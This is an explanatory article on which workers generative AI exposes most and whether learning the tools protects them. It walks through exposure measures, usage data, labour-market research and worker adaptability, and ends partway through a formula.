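# Which workers generative AI exposes most, and whether learning the tools protects them

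## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code and other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. It became widely used after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it can now do many of the tasks that employers pay office workers and software developers to do. Economists want to know which workers stand to lose from this, and whether learning the tools makes a worker any safer. A popular answer to the second question is that workers will lose their jobs to people who use AI, not to AI itself.

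### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version comes from Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, who told the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in May 2023 that "It's somebody using AI that will take your job." Mok, in *It's not AI that is going to take your job*, reported his reasoning that a nurse with a medical AI tool becomes much more capable, that the tools help average workers most, and that every job will change. The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report*, released at the same summit, was gloomier. Whiting (2023), in *Growth Summit 2023*, summarised its forecast that many clerical and secretarial roles would decline quickly because of AI. That forecast was about whole occupations, whereas Baldwin was talking about individuals within them.

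A year later Baldwin was unsure whether he had coined the phrase, according to Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), and with good reason, since similar lines had appeared by 2017. That year, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee ended Harvard Business Review's *The Business of Artificial Intelligence* by forecasting that, over the next decade, managers who use AI would replace managers who don't. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Book (2024) that he tweeted a version about radiologists the same year. He repeated the argument that November at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, he was answering the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outdo radiologists within five years. By 2019 Langlotz had used the line to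 conclude an editorial, quoted in RSNA's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

The formula predates generative AI. In 1987, Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute wrote that computers would not replace teachers, but that teachers who used computers would eventually replace those who didn't. Language teachers still repeat it, for instance in *Introduction*, a book chapter on technology in their field.

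Radiology is the case where the most time has passed since the prediction. In the interview with Book, Langlotz called the old fears of replacement unfounded and said that the profession has a rising volume of work and too few radiologists. This is evidence against Hinton's forecast, but much weaker evidence for the other half of the slogan, that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't, because employers don't need to replace anyone during a shortage.

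Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has since become the claim's most prominent advocate. In the transcript of the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), Huang calls it "unquestionable" that you will lose your job to somebody who uses AI and not to an AI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Huang was more careful, and thought it unlikely that "most people" would lose a job to AI. Nvidia sells the hardware the tools run on, so Huang stands to gain if everyone uses them.

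### The relative effect and the occupation-wide effect

Baldwin's sentence contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is about the *relative effect*, which is how workers who use the tools fare compared with similar workers who do not. For example, a paralegal who drafts with AI may keep her job when the firm lets go of a colleague who refuses to. The second is about the *occupation-wide effect*, which is what happens to total employment and pay in an occupation once the tools are in general use. To measure that, one would compare the number of paralegals firms employ with the number they would have employed without the tools.

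The relative effect can be positive while the occupation-wide effect is negative, because skill with the tools helps determine who gets the remaining jobs but not how many there are. If firms come to need 80 paralegals where they needed 100, then 20 will lose their jobs even if all 100 have learned the tools.

Typists are the usual historical example of an occupation that declined even though learning the new tool was sensible for each worker. Choudary (2025), in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, calls the slogan "True, but utterly useless" and describes the arrival of word processors. Typists sold accuracy and speed, which were valuable because a single error could mean retyping a page. Word processors made corrections easy. Learning to use one made sense for a typist competing with other typists, but managers and clerks could now type their own documents, and typing no longer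 justified a full-time post. The case shows that this can happen but not how often, and Choudary gives no employment figures.

Huang's advice has the same problem. Huang said that most people will lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI, and concluded that "we have to make sure that everybody uses AI." But if everybody uses it, using it no longer gives anyone an advantage, and only the occupation-wide effect matters. At the Milken Institute event, Huang also called AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history and told the audience that they all already knew how to program with it. A skill they all have seems unlikely to protect any of them from losing a job to another.

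Some employers now report the occupation-wide effect at their own companies. Jack Dorsey announced in early 2026 that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Such announcements deserve some suspicion, because *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that some of these layoffs seem to come from over-hiring in the pandemic or a wish to free up cash for AI investment. Even if Dorsey's explanation is right, it concerns how many jobs Block needed, and an employee's fluency with the tools could at most have affected who kept one.

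The effect on an occupation as a whole can also be positive. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that employment depends on how much of the work the technology automates, how much more customers buy when productivity gains lower prices, and whether new tasks appear. If lower prices raise demand enough, an occupation can adopt the tools and still grow. In that case, even a worker who ignored the tools might keep a job, but earn less than colleagues who used them.

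### Tasks, exposure and displacement

Research on AI and work mostly starts with tasks rather than whole jobs. A *task* is one piece of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause, reconciling a bank statement or writing a test for code. An *occupation* is a bundle of tasks. A programmer writes code, but also reads other people's code, settles with a client what the program should do, and answers the phone when a server fails at night. Huang similarly distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks, and uses the distinction to argue that automating tasks need not eliminate professions. That is right, but it leaves open how many people an employer needs once software does half the tasks in an occupation.

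*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or that people already use it for. If a paralegal's job consists of ten tasks and AI could speed up six, the job's exposure is 60 percent. Researchers have built several scoring systems on this idea. A high score does not by itself mean job loss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the usual measures cover whether automation is technically feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms adopt it.

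*Displacement* means losing a job, or not being hired, because AI has reduced the need for one's work. For example, if a software company planned to recruit four junior programmers this year but recruits only one because its senior staff can manage with AI, three people are displaced even though nobody was laid off. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's impact more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in the layoffs that make the news.

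A person or firm can also use the same tool in different ways. *Automation use* means having AI do a task in place of a person, as when a company lets the software answer customers' billing questions and no employee reads the replies. *Complementary use* means using AI to help a person do the task, as when a support agent asks for a draft, corrects it and sends it. A programmer's use is automation if they accept AI's bug fix without reading it, and complementary if they ask AI why the bug occurs and then fix it themselves.

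The boundary between these uses is blurry. In some experiments, participants submitted the AI's output unchanged, a habit that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting". Those participants nominally had help with a task, but the software did it. Complementary use may also reduce the number of jobs. A programmer who supervises AI well may do the work of three, and whether the other two keep their jobs depends on how much software the employer wants.

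### Selection and difference-in-differences

The relative effect is hard to measure because of *selection*, meaning that people who take up the tools may already differ from those who do not. Angelo reports a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which workers who used AI were three times as likely to have had a promotion and a pay rise in the past year as workers who were slow to adopt it. Using AI may have led to the promotions, but ambitious people may also be quicker to try new tools, and well-run, growing departments may be quicker to buy them. Both would produce promotions with or without AI. In the same survey, 60 percent of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refused to adopt AI, so users could also do better because managers reward visible enthusiasm, whether or not it improves output.

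A common remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a group that got the treatment (here, the AI tool) with the change in a group that did not. In an invented example, some bookkeepers at a large firm start using an AI tool in early 2024 and others never do. Their average weekly pay is as follows.

| Group | January 2024, before the tool | January 2026 | Change |
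|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $1,100 | $1,130 | +$30 |
| Non-users | $1,000 | $980 | −$20 |

A survey in January 2026 would show users earning $150 more than non-users, but $100 of that gap existed before anyone had the tool and is due to selection, not AI. Users' pay rose $30 over the two years, but that figure leaves out the effect of whatever lowered non-users' pay by $20 in the same period. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-users' change from the users' change: 30 − (−20) = $50.

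The $50 is the effect of the tool only if, without it, users' pay would have followed the same path as non-users' pay, falling by $20 to $1,080. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, so economists check whether the two groups' pay moved in parallel in earlier years. Suppose the gap between the groups had been $50 in January 2022. Then it was already widening by $50 every two years, and the tool may have added nothing.

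The assumption fails in real data too. Economists use the same method to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Brookings, the American think tank, describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. SIEPR also lists pandemic over-hiring and remote work as alternative explanations.

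Comparing users with non-users has another limit that bears directly on the popular claim, because it cancels out anything that happens to both groups, including any harm AI does to the occupation as a whole. Suppose that without AI both groups of bookkeepers would have had a $50 rise, taking users to $1,150 and non-users to $1,050. Given the pay in the table, AI has then cost users $20 and non-users $70. The method still returns +$50, which is the true relative effect but doesn't show that AI lowered pay for both groups.

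Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable when users gain at non-users' expense. If a bookkeeper with AI takes clients from a colleague without it, the tool has lowered the colleague's pay, which is supposed to show what bookkeepers would earn without AI. Baldwin's slogan describes this situation, so the more often it holds, the more the comparison overstates what the tool adds.

### What the tools can do in late 2026

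The leading tools are now agents, systems that take a goal, work through many steps on their own and return finished work. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern", which it defines, as quoted in Gear Live (2026), as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met this goal. Its agents were logging about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours that a person worked. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Even at OpenAI, most staff use agents sparingly, and only a few are comfortable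 running many at once.

Much of the evidence on individual workers comes from an earlier period, when the tools were chatbots that answered one request at a time or assistants that suggested the next lines of code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in September 2025 that over 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that most relied on OpenAI's GPT models or products built on them. A person using such a chatbot had to break up the work, ask for each piece and put the answers together, so those experiments mostly measured complementary use. An agent can do much of the breaking up and putting together itself. "Learning the tools" used to mean learning to phrase a good request, and now means learning to specify a day's work and check the result. A worker who was skilled at phrasing requests in 2023 may or may not be good at specifying and checking work.

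## How exposure is measured and which occupations score highest

The best-known exposure scores also date from the chatbot period. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many of the tasks in the US economy could be done faster with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper used 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists what people in each occupation do. Economists were still using these scores in employment studies published in 2026 (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). Anthropic and the US government have also built them into their own measures.

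### Rating tasks by the time saved

A rater takes one task and judges whether an LLM would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. No loss of quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The rater then chooses a label:

- E0, no exposure: the LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through a chat window, can halve the time.
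- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone cannot halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it could.

Tasks that depend on images had their own label, E3, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis. A tool that saves a third of the time on a task falls short of their 50 percent threshold for exposure. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and say they set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

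The next step turns task labels into scores for an occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, the three scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The first measure is a lower bound and the last is an upper bound. Eloundou and colleagues use β most, which gives half credit to tasks that still need somebody to build and pay for extra software.

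Suppose an insurance claims clerk has ten tasks. Three are E1: writing to claimants, summarising medical reports and explaining policies in plain language. Four are E2, such as checking a claim against the customer's payment history, which an LLM can do only if someone connects it to the insurer's records. The other three, such as inspecting a damaged car, are E0. The clerk's α is 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.7.

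That example gives every task the same weight. For some results, Eloundou and colleagues instead gave tasks labeled core in O\*NET twice the weight of supplementary ones. If the clerk's three E0 tasks were core and the other seven supplementary, the weights would add up to 13 and the scores would fall to 0.23, 0.38 and 0.54.

Very different jobs can have the same β. An occupation whose ten tasks are all E2 also scores 0.5, although a chatbot alone could not halve the time needed for any of them.

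On the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ. Measured by β, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed.

The raters were GPT-4, annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and the paper's authors. People and GPT-4 broadly agreed on which occupations were exposed but agreed much less on single tasks, and their five most exposed occupations by β do not overlap. The human raters put survey researchers first (84 percent), followed by writers and authors, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists and, surprisingly, animal scientists. GPT-4 put mathematicians first (100 percent), followed by blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks.

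Some of the human annotators' errors arose because they mostly rated general work activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails confirmations, and an LLM can do far more for the merchant. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that their annotators knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so they were guessing about much of the work they rated.

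### Measures built on abilities, global tasks and combined rankings

An older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) is based on abilities rather than tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how it works. Felten and his colleagues picked ten areas where AI was advancing fast, such as reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and strategy games. They then asked 2,000 people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 200 for each area, whether the technology could be used for each of 52 human abilities that O\*NET lists. An occupation scores high if the abilities that people linked to AI are important and common in it. Scores are relative, with the average occupation at 0 and a range from −2.67 to 1.53 across 774 occupations.

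The Felten score differs from the Eloundou rubric in several ways. Respondents judged whether an AI technology was relevant to an ability, not how much time it would save on a task. The data come from 2020, before ChatGPT, and image recognition and games count as much as language. The score has no natural zero, so a 1.2 cannot be read as a share of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that the Felten score was mostly unrelated to theirs after accounting for other measures.

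The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, needed a measure that would fit countries other than the United States. For the 2025 version of its global index, it started from the Polish classification of occupations, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks. It surveyed 1,640 workers about how far generative AI could automate a sample of these tasks, had experts review the answers, and used an AI model to extend the scores to the international classification of occupations.

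The ILO's researchers then sorted exposed occupations into four levels by the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much those scores vary. The average alone cannot distinguish a job where AI could do a fair amount of every task from one where it could do half the tasks completely and the rest not at all. Occupations at the top level have high scores and little variation, so few of their tasks have low scores. Clerical jobs score highest. The index puts a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent at the top level.

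The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five existing measures to create its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The categories came out in 2026 and cover 831 occupations. Three of the measures are theoretical: Felten's index, the Eloundou ratings, and ratings by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had an earlier OpenAI model apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two are based on records of what people used AI for, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

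BLS converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, so that an occupation at 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of the others. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two usage sources. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

The method smooths out the quirks of any one source, but the sources are not fully independent. Two of the three theoretical sources use the Eloundou rubric, so when Felten's index disagrees with both, the median comes from one of those two. Anthropic's usage measure also relies on the Eloundou ratings, which means a single 2023 rubric influences three of the five sources. The categories are also relative, so they would not change if AI became able to speed up twice as many tasks in every occupation.

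### Observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduces a measure called observed exposure, built from Anthropic's records of what customers ask its AI model, Claude, to do. The Eloundou scores measure which tasks an LLM could speed up, while observed exposure measures which of those tasks people already give to Claude at work.

Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula. A task gets a score above zero only if it passes two tests. The first is feasibility: the Eloundou ratings must put it at 0.5 or more, meaning E1 or E2. The second is use: it must appear at least 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic, which is about 0.0025 percent of the total. A task that passes both scores

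0.5 + 0.5 × (share of its use that is automation).

Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores across the occupation, weighted by an estimate of the time that workers spend on each.

For example, seven of the claims clerk's ten tasks pass the feasibility test. Suppose four of those also appear often enough in Claude's traffic to count. Customers fully automate two of them, which score 1 each. Use of the third is half automation, so it scores 0.75, and use of the fourth is entirely complementary, so it scores 0.5. The other six tasks score 0. If the clerk spends equal time on all ten, observed exposure is 3.25 ÷ 10, or about 33 percent, compared with a β of 50 percent and a ζ of 70 percent.

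Massenkoff and McCrory give automation more weight because they think work people hand over entirely is a better sign of coming effects on jobs than work they do with help. According to Steele and Cruz, Anthropic uses a classifier to tell the two apart. It counts a conversation as automation if the user takes the result with little or no further input, and as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, if the user works through an idea with Claude, asks for an explanation or has it check a draft.

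Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the half weight is a judgment call, but report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under other reasonable choices. They also call the result a measure of displacement risk. That goes further than the data, because a conversation with Claude shows how someone did a task, not whether the employer then needed fewer people.

Computer programmers have the highest exposure score, at 74.5 percent. *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) lists the next five as customer service representatives (70.1), data entry keyers (67.1), medical record specialists (66.7), market research analysts and marketing specialists (64.8), and sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing (62.8). *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* (CBS News) lists the remaining four of the top ten as financial and investment analysts (57), software quality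 assurance analysts (52), information security analysts (49) and computer user support specialists (47). Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

In most occupations, AI use falls far short of what the Eloundou ratings suggest is possible. For computer and mathematical jobs, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94 percent of tasks and observed exposure at 33 percent. Part of that gap is probably due to how the two measures are defined. The theoretical figure seems to give E2 tasks full credit, as ζ does, since β averages only about 0.5 in occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Observed exposure also gives only half credit for complementary use.

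Much of the gap is real, though. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed but which users don't give Claude. Among the possible reasons, Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints and the need for particular software or for a person to check the work. The raters seem to have underrated exposure less often, because 97 percent of the Claude use studied was for tasks they had marked E1 or E2.

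Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users that spring and asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Across occupations, their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. A typical worker might well give a lower figure, because the respondents already used Claude often and about 30 percent of them had computer or mathematical jobs.

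### OpenAI's framework for sorting exposed jobs

Richmond (2026) argued in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report published in April, that exposure alone is too blunt to show which jobs are in trouble, and added two considerations. One is whether the work needs a person, which may be because the law requires someone to sign or take responsibility, because the service depends on trust or care, or because the work is physical. The other is demand elasticity, which is how much more of something customers buy when it gets cheaper. If a 10 percent price cut leads them to buy 15 percent more, the elasticity is −1.5.

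Richmond sorted 921 occupations, with about 148 million US jobs, in three steps. Occupations where AI cannot do much of the work face "less immediate change" and hold 46 percent of jobs. Among the rest, occupations may grow if cheaper output would bring in enough new customers (12 percent of jobs). In the remaining occupations, AI could reduce the number of workers needed. Richmond expects those where a person is still essential to reorganise, with possible cuts (24 percent), and rates those where no one is essential at high risk of automation (18 percent).

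Court reporters rank in the top five on some exposure measures, but the job still needs a person because the law in most US jurisdictions requires one to certify each transcript. AI can likewise take on some of teachers' and nurses' tasks, such as lesson plans and patient notes, but somebody has to be in the classroom or at the bedside.

The demand estimates are the weakest part. Richmond used a version of GPT-5.4 to estimate how customers would respond over two to three years to a 10 percent price cut in each occupation's output. Demand was among the most responsive for software developers and graphic designers, and among the least for firefighters and home health aides. Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with published research, but the only exact figures it compares side by side differ substantially. A study of teachers in Wisconsin found −0.72, while the model's estimates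 for teachers are between −0.3 and −0.45. Richmond describes the estimates as rough indicators and says its categories are not forecasts of job losses.

The report also presents ChatGPT use as validation of the categories, but the evidence is thinner than Richmond suggests. Observed use covers 23.8 percent of task time in the high-risk jobs, 22.7 percent in the jobs Richmond expects to grow, and 6.4 percent in the jobs with less immediate change. The usage data can distinguish exposed jobs from unexposed ones, but the exposure scores already did that. The data don't confirm the guess built into the model about how customers will respond, which is all that separates some growing occupations from those at high risk.

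### Occupations that rank high, middle and low

Most recent measures agree on which occupations are most and least exposed. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) compares observed Claude use with the 2023 ratings and with new ratings from three newer models, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral. Programmers, market research analysts, financial analysts and software testers score high on both observed use and the new ratings. For each occupation, the table below gives the share of tasks in its broad group that an LLM could speed up, as Yanatma reports from Anthropic's data, and the observed exposure of the occupation itself or, where marked, of its group. The last column draws on the new ratings for the top four rows and on Richmond for lawyers and teachers.

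| Level | Occupation | LLM could speed up (group), % | Observed exposure, % | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Computer programmers | 94 | 75 | Still high on the newer ratings |
| High | Customer service representatives | 90 | 70 | Newer ratings match or exceed the 2023 ones for some models |
| High | Data entry keyers | 90 | 67 | Newer ratings are lower than the 2023 ones |
| High | Market research analysts | 94 | 65 | Newer ratings match or exceed the 2023 ones |
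| Middle | Lawyers | 89 | 20 (group) | A licensed person must take responsibility |
| Middle | Teachers | 62 | 18 (group) | Pupils need a person in the room |
| Middle | Architects and engineers | 85 | about 4 (group) | The widest gap between capability and use |
| Low | Motorcycle mechanics | 18 | 0 | Physical work |
| Low | Cooks and dishwashers | 17 | 0 | Physical work |

The high rows are office jobs that consist mostly of reading, writing or entering information on a computer. Their workers are on average better paid, more educated and more often women than workers in unexposed jobs. The low rows are manual jobs. In the middle rows, how exposed an occupation looks depends on the measure. Engineers are nearly as exposed as office clerks when exposure is measured by capability, but close to cooks when it is measured by Claude use.

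### Why the measures disagree

Exposure measures disagree partly because some predate LLMs, and researchers then expected machines to take over routine and manual work first. The most cited of these older measures, by Frey and Osborne (2017), estimated the chance that a computer could take over a whole job, and treated creativity and social skill as obstacles. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that its own index of exposure to generative AI has a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's, so occupations near the top of one list tend to be near the bottom of the other. The new index's correlation with other measures of generative AI exposure is between 0.75 and 0.80. Mixing old and new scores, or using a pre-2022 list of "jobs at risk" today, is therefore likely to identify the wrong workers.

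Newer measures differ mainly in how they weight E2 tasks. The clerk from the earlier example is 30 percent exposed if E2 tasks are excluded and 70 percent exposed if they get full weight. Mouchel and colleagues tested how much this matters by having seven newer models rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks again. When E2 tasks get half weight, as in β, fewer workers are exposed under the index they calibrated to Claude use than under the 2023 ratings. When only E1 tasks count, more workers are exposed under their index.

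The likely reason is that their raters assumed a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software, so more tasks pass the test without special tools and fewer need the E2 label. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much one wants to count software that nobody has built yet. For studying which workers are under pressure this year, α is probably the better measure, while ζ is more useful for advising a student about the next decade.

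### Scores age, and usage data reflect the customers

The 2023 ratings are based on weaker AI than workers now face. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the raters were assuming an LLM that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. That model could not have done the day-long software tasks that agents now often finish. Richmond gives two examples from software development. The older ratings treat training users and meeting with management as less exposed, but AI can now do both in some formats. BLS says that its theoretical sources assume capabilities no later than mid-2023, so its 2026 table partly reflects what AI could do three years earlier.

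Usage data are more recent but come from one company's customers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer product and 52 percent of its business traffic, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but account for 0.7 percent of conversations. A low score can therefore mean that AI isn't useful in a job, or that its workers use another product or none.

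The customers also change. Between the first release of Anthropic's usage data and the fifth, fourteen months later, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quartile of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this more to new products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than to improvements in the model.

Results also vary with which company's records are used. Steele and Cruz found that people at work use ChatGPT heavily to make decisions and find information, whereas advising and teaching rank higher among the uses of Claude. Matching conversations to tasks also introduces errors. Yin and Ogut cite a finding that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are matched to editing written documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing 1.6 percent of workers.

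To see how much Claude's customer base affects the results, Yin and Ogut built a version of Anthropic's measure that weights occupations by their share of Claude conversations, then replaced those shares with shares of employment. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries ranked near the top when weighted by conversations. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest when weighted by employment, and statistical assistants fell 340 places. If a government divided $10 billion of retraining money according to the conversation-weighted ranking, 39 percent would go to occupations that don't count as exposed in the employment-weighted one.

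This is a serious warning, but the size of the shift may not carry over to the published scores. Anthropic's formula is based on whether a task's use passes a threshold, and use beyond that doesn't raise the score. Statistical assistants and actuaries are not in its top ten. The employment-weighted ranking also depends on the size of each occupation, so cashiers may rank high on it partly because there are so many of them. Customer service representatives are near the top either way, so their high ranking seems fairly reliable.

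One response to these problems is to average several measures of exposure. Steele and Cruz combined five, including their own, which draws on Claude and ChatGPT data, and found that jobs in healthcare practice offer the best mix of high pay and low exposure. BLS also combines five sources to set its exposure categories. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one measure to the next, but not errors the measures share. All five of BLS's sources treat an occupation as a set of separate items, so none of them accounts for a task that delays the rest of the job, or for one that becomes more valuable when AI does the others.

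The exposure scores also mostly leave out demand, cost and liability. The Eloundou test concerns a worker's time, so a task passes even if the software costs more than the hours it saves, or if a firm would never risk being sued over a mistake. Observed exposure reflects some of this indirectly, since people tend not to use tools that are too expensive or illegal, but it doesn't separate those reasons from slow adoption. OpenAI's framework is the only one of these measures that explicitly includes demand and legal responsibility. Its estimates of them come from a language model, which is the kind of product OpenAI sells, and it leaves out what the AI costs to run.

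## Who holds the exposed jobs and who could most easily find another

Workers in the most exposed jobs earn more and have more schooling than workers in the least exposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory used a US government household survey to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent whose jobs score zero. The data cover August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so the tools could not yet have changed who held the jobs. The exposed group earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, versus 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. They were also older, 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian.

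Some of that contrast arises because the comparison group is jobs that score zero, which tend to pay badly. The comparison also leaves out the 45 percent of workers in between, so it shows the gap between the two ends but not how pay rises with each step in exposure.

### Women and men, rich countries and poor ones

Women are more exposed than men mainly because they more often do office support work, as secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, while men more often work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applies the ILO's four-level index to survey data from dozens of countries. It treats the top two levels as a risk of automation and the lower two as jobs that AI would mostly assist. In high-income countries, about 17 percent of working women and 11 percent of working men hold jobs at the top two levels.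 In low-income countries, the share is below 3 percent for both. A 2026 ILO brief on gender, which counts occupations instead of workers, finds that 16 percent of female-dominated occupations are in the highest risk categories, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that exposed workers in the United States are older than unexposed ones. But in upper-middle-income countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 face automation risk, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Both findings can be true because the unexposed group in the American study includes many jobs that young people take, while older workers in countries that grew richer recently are probably less likely to have office jobs.

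Exposure also rises with national income. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 32 percent of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and about 15 percent in low-income ones. The ILO brief gives figures of 41 and 11 percent, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Most of the gap comes from jobs at risk of automation, which are more common in rich countries. The gap is much smaller among graduates, of whom 32.5 percent are exposed in low-income countries and 37.7 percent in high-income ones.

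Generative AI may harm workers in poorer countries before it helps them. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access. Those without it are mostly workers AI could assist, such as shop assistants. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3 percent of shop assistants are online. In low-income countries, 72 percent of graduates whose jobs are at risk of automation are online. But the surveys mostly measure internet access at home or in private life, which is only a rough guide to what an employer could install. Gmyrek and colleagues also found that workers in poorer countries do fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title in richer countries, so the standard scores probably overstate their exposure.

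### How this differs from earlier automation

The first factories displaced skilled artisans and hired less skilled workers, but since the Second World War automation has mostly replaced routine work in the middle and lower parts of the pay scale, much of it in factories. Well-paid analysts, programmers and managers are now also among the workers most exposed to generative AI. But much of the clerical work at the ILO's highest exposure level still follows set procedures, like the work that earlier computers took over.

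Jetha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model exposure and precarious occupations*, tested whether insecure jobs are more exposed to large language models, as they were to earlier technologies. They combined the Eloundou scores with Canada's Labour Force Survey for 2021 to 2024, covering 512 occupations. For each occupation they calculated the share of workers in each of four groups: those with a temporary contract, those with low pay (under two-thirds of the median hourly wage), those whose hours vary from week to week, and those who work part-time but want at least 30 hours. An occupation has low precarity if it is in the worst quarter on none of these measures, and very high precarity if it is in the worst quarter on three or four.

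The least precarious occupations had an average exposure of 0.386 and the most precarious 0.205, after adjusting for sex, age, education, industry and province. Irregular hours had the strongest link to exposure. Low pay had no link after the adjustment, which suggests that well-paid jobs are more exposed largely because of who does them and which industries they are in.

The Canadian result concerns how secure a job is while someone holds it. A permanent post with fixed hours counts as secure, but that security ends if the worker is laid off. How much the layoff hurts depends on the worker's other resources and options.

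### Measuring the capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of how well workers in each occupation could manage a move to another job. Sam Manning also co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, and the index is designed to sit alongside that paper's β scores. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and has four parts:

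- Savings: the median net liquid wealth of people in the occupation, which is their total wealth minus unsecured debt and minus the value of their stake in homes, vehicles and businesses. The index uses the logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations.
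- Local density: the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work, as a proxy for how many other jobs are nearby.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills part is a weighted average over all the occupations a worker could move to:

T = Σ E × s × (1 + g) ÷ Σ E × (1 + g)

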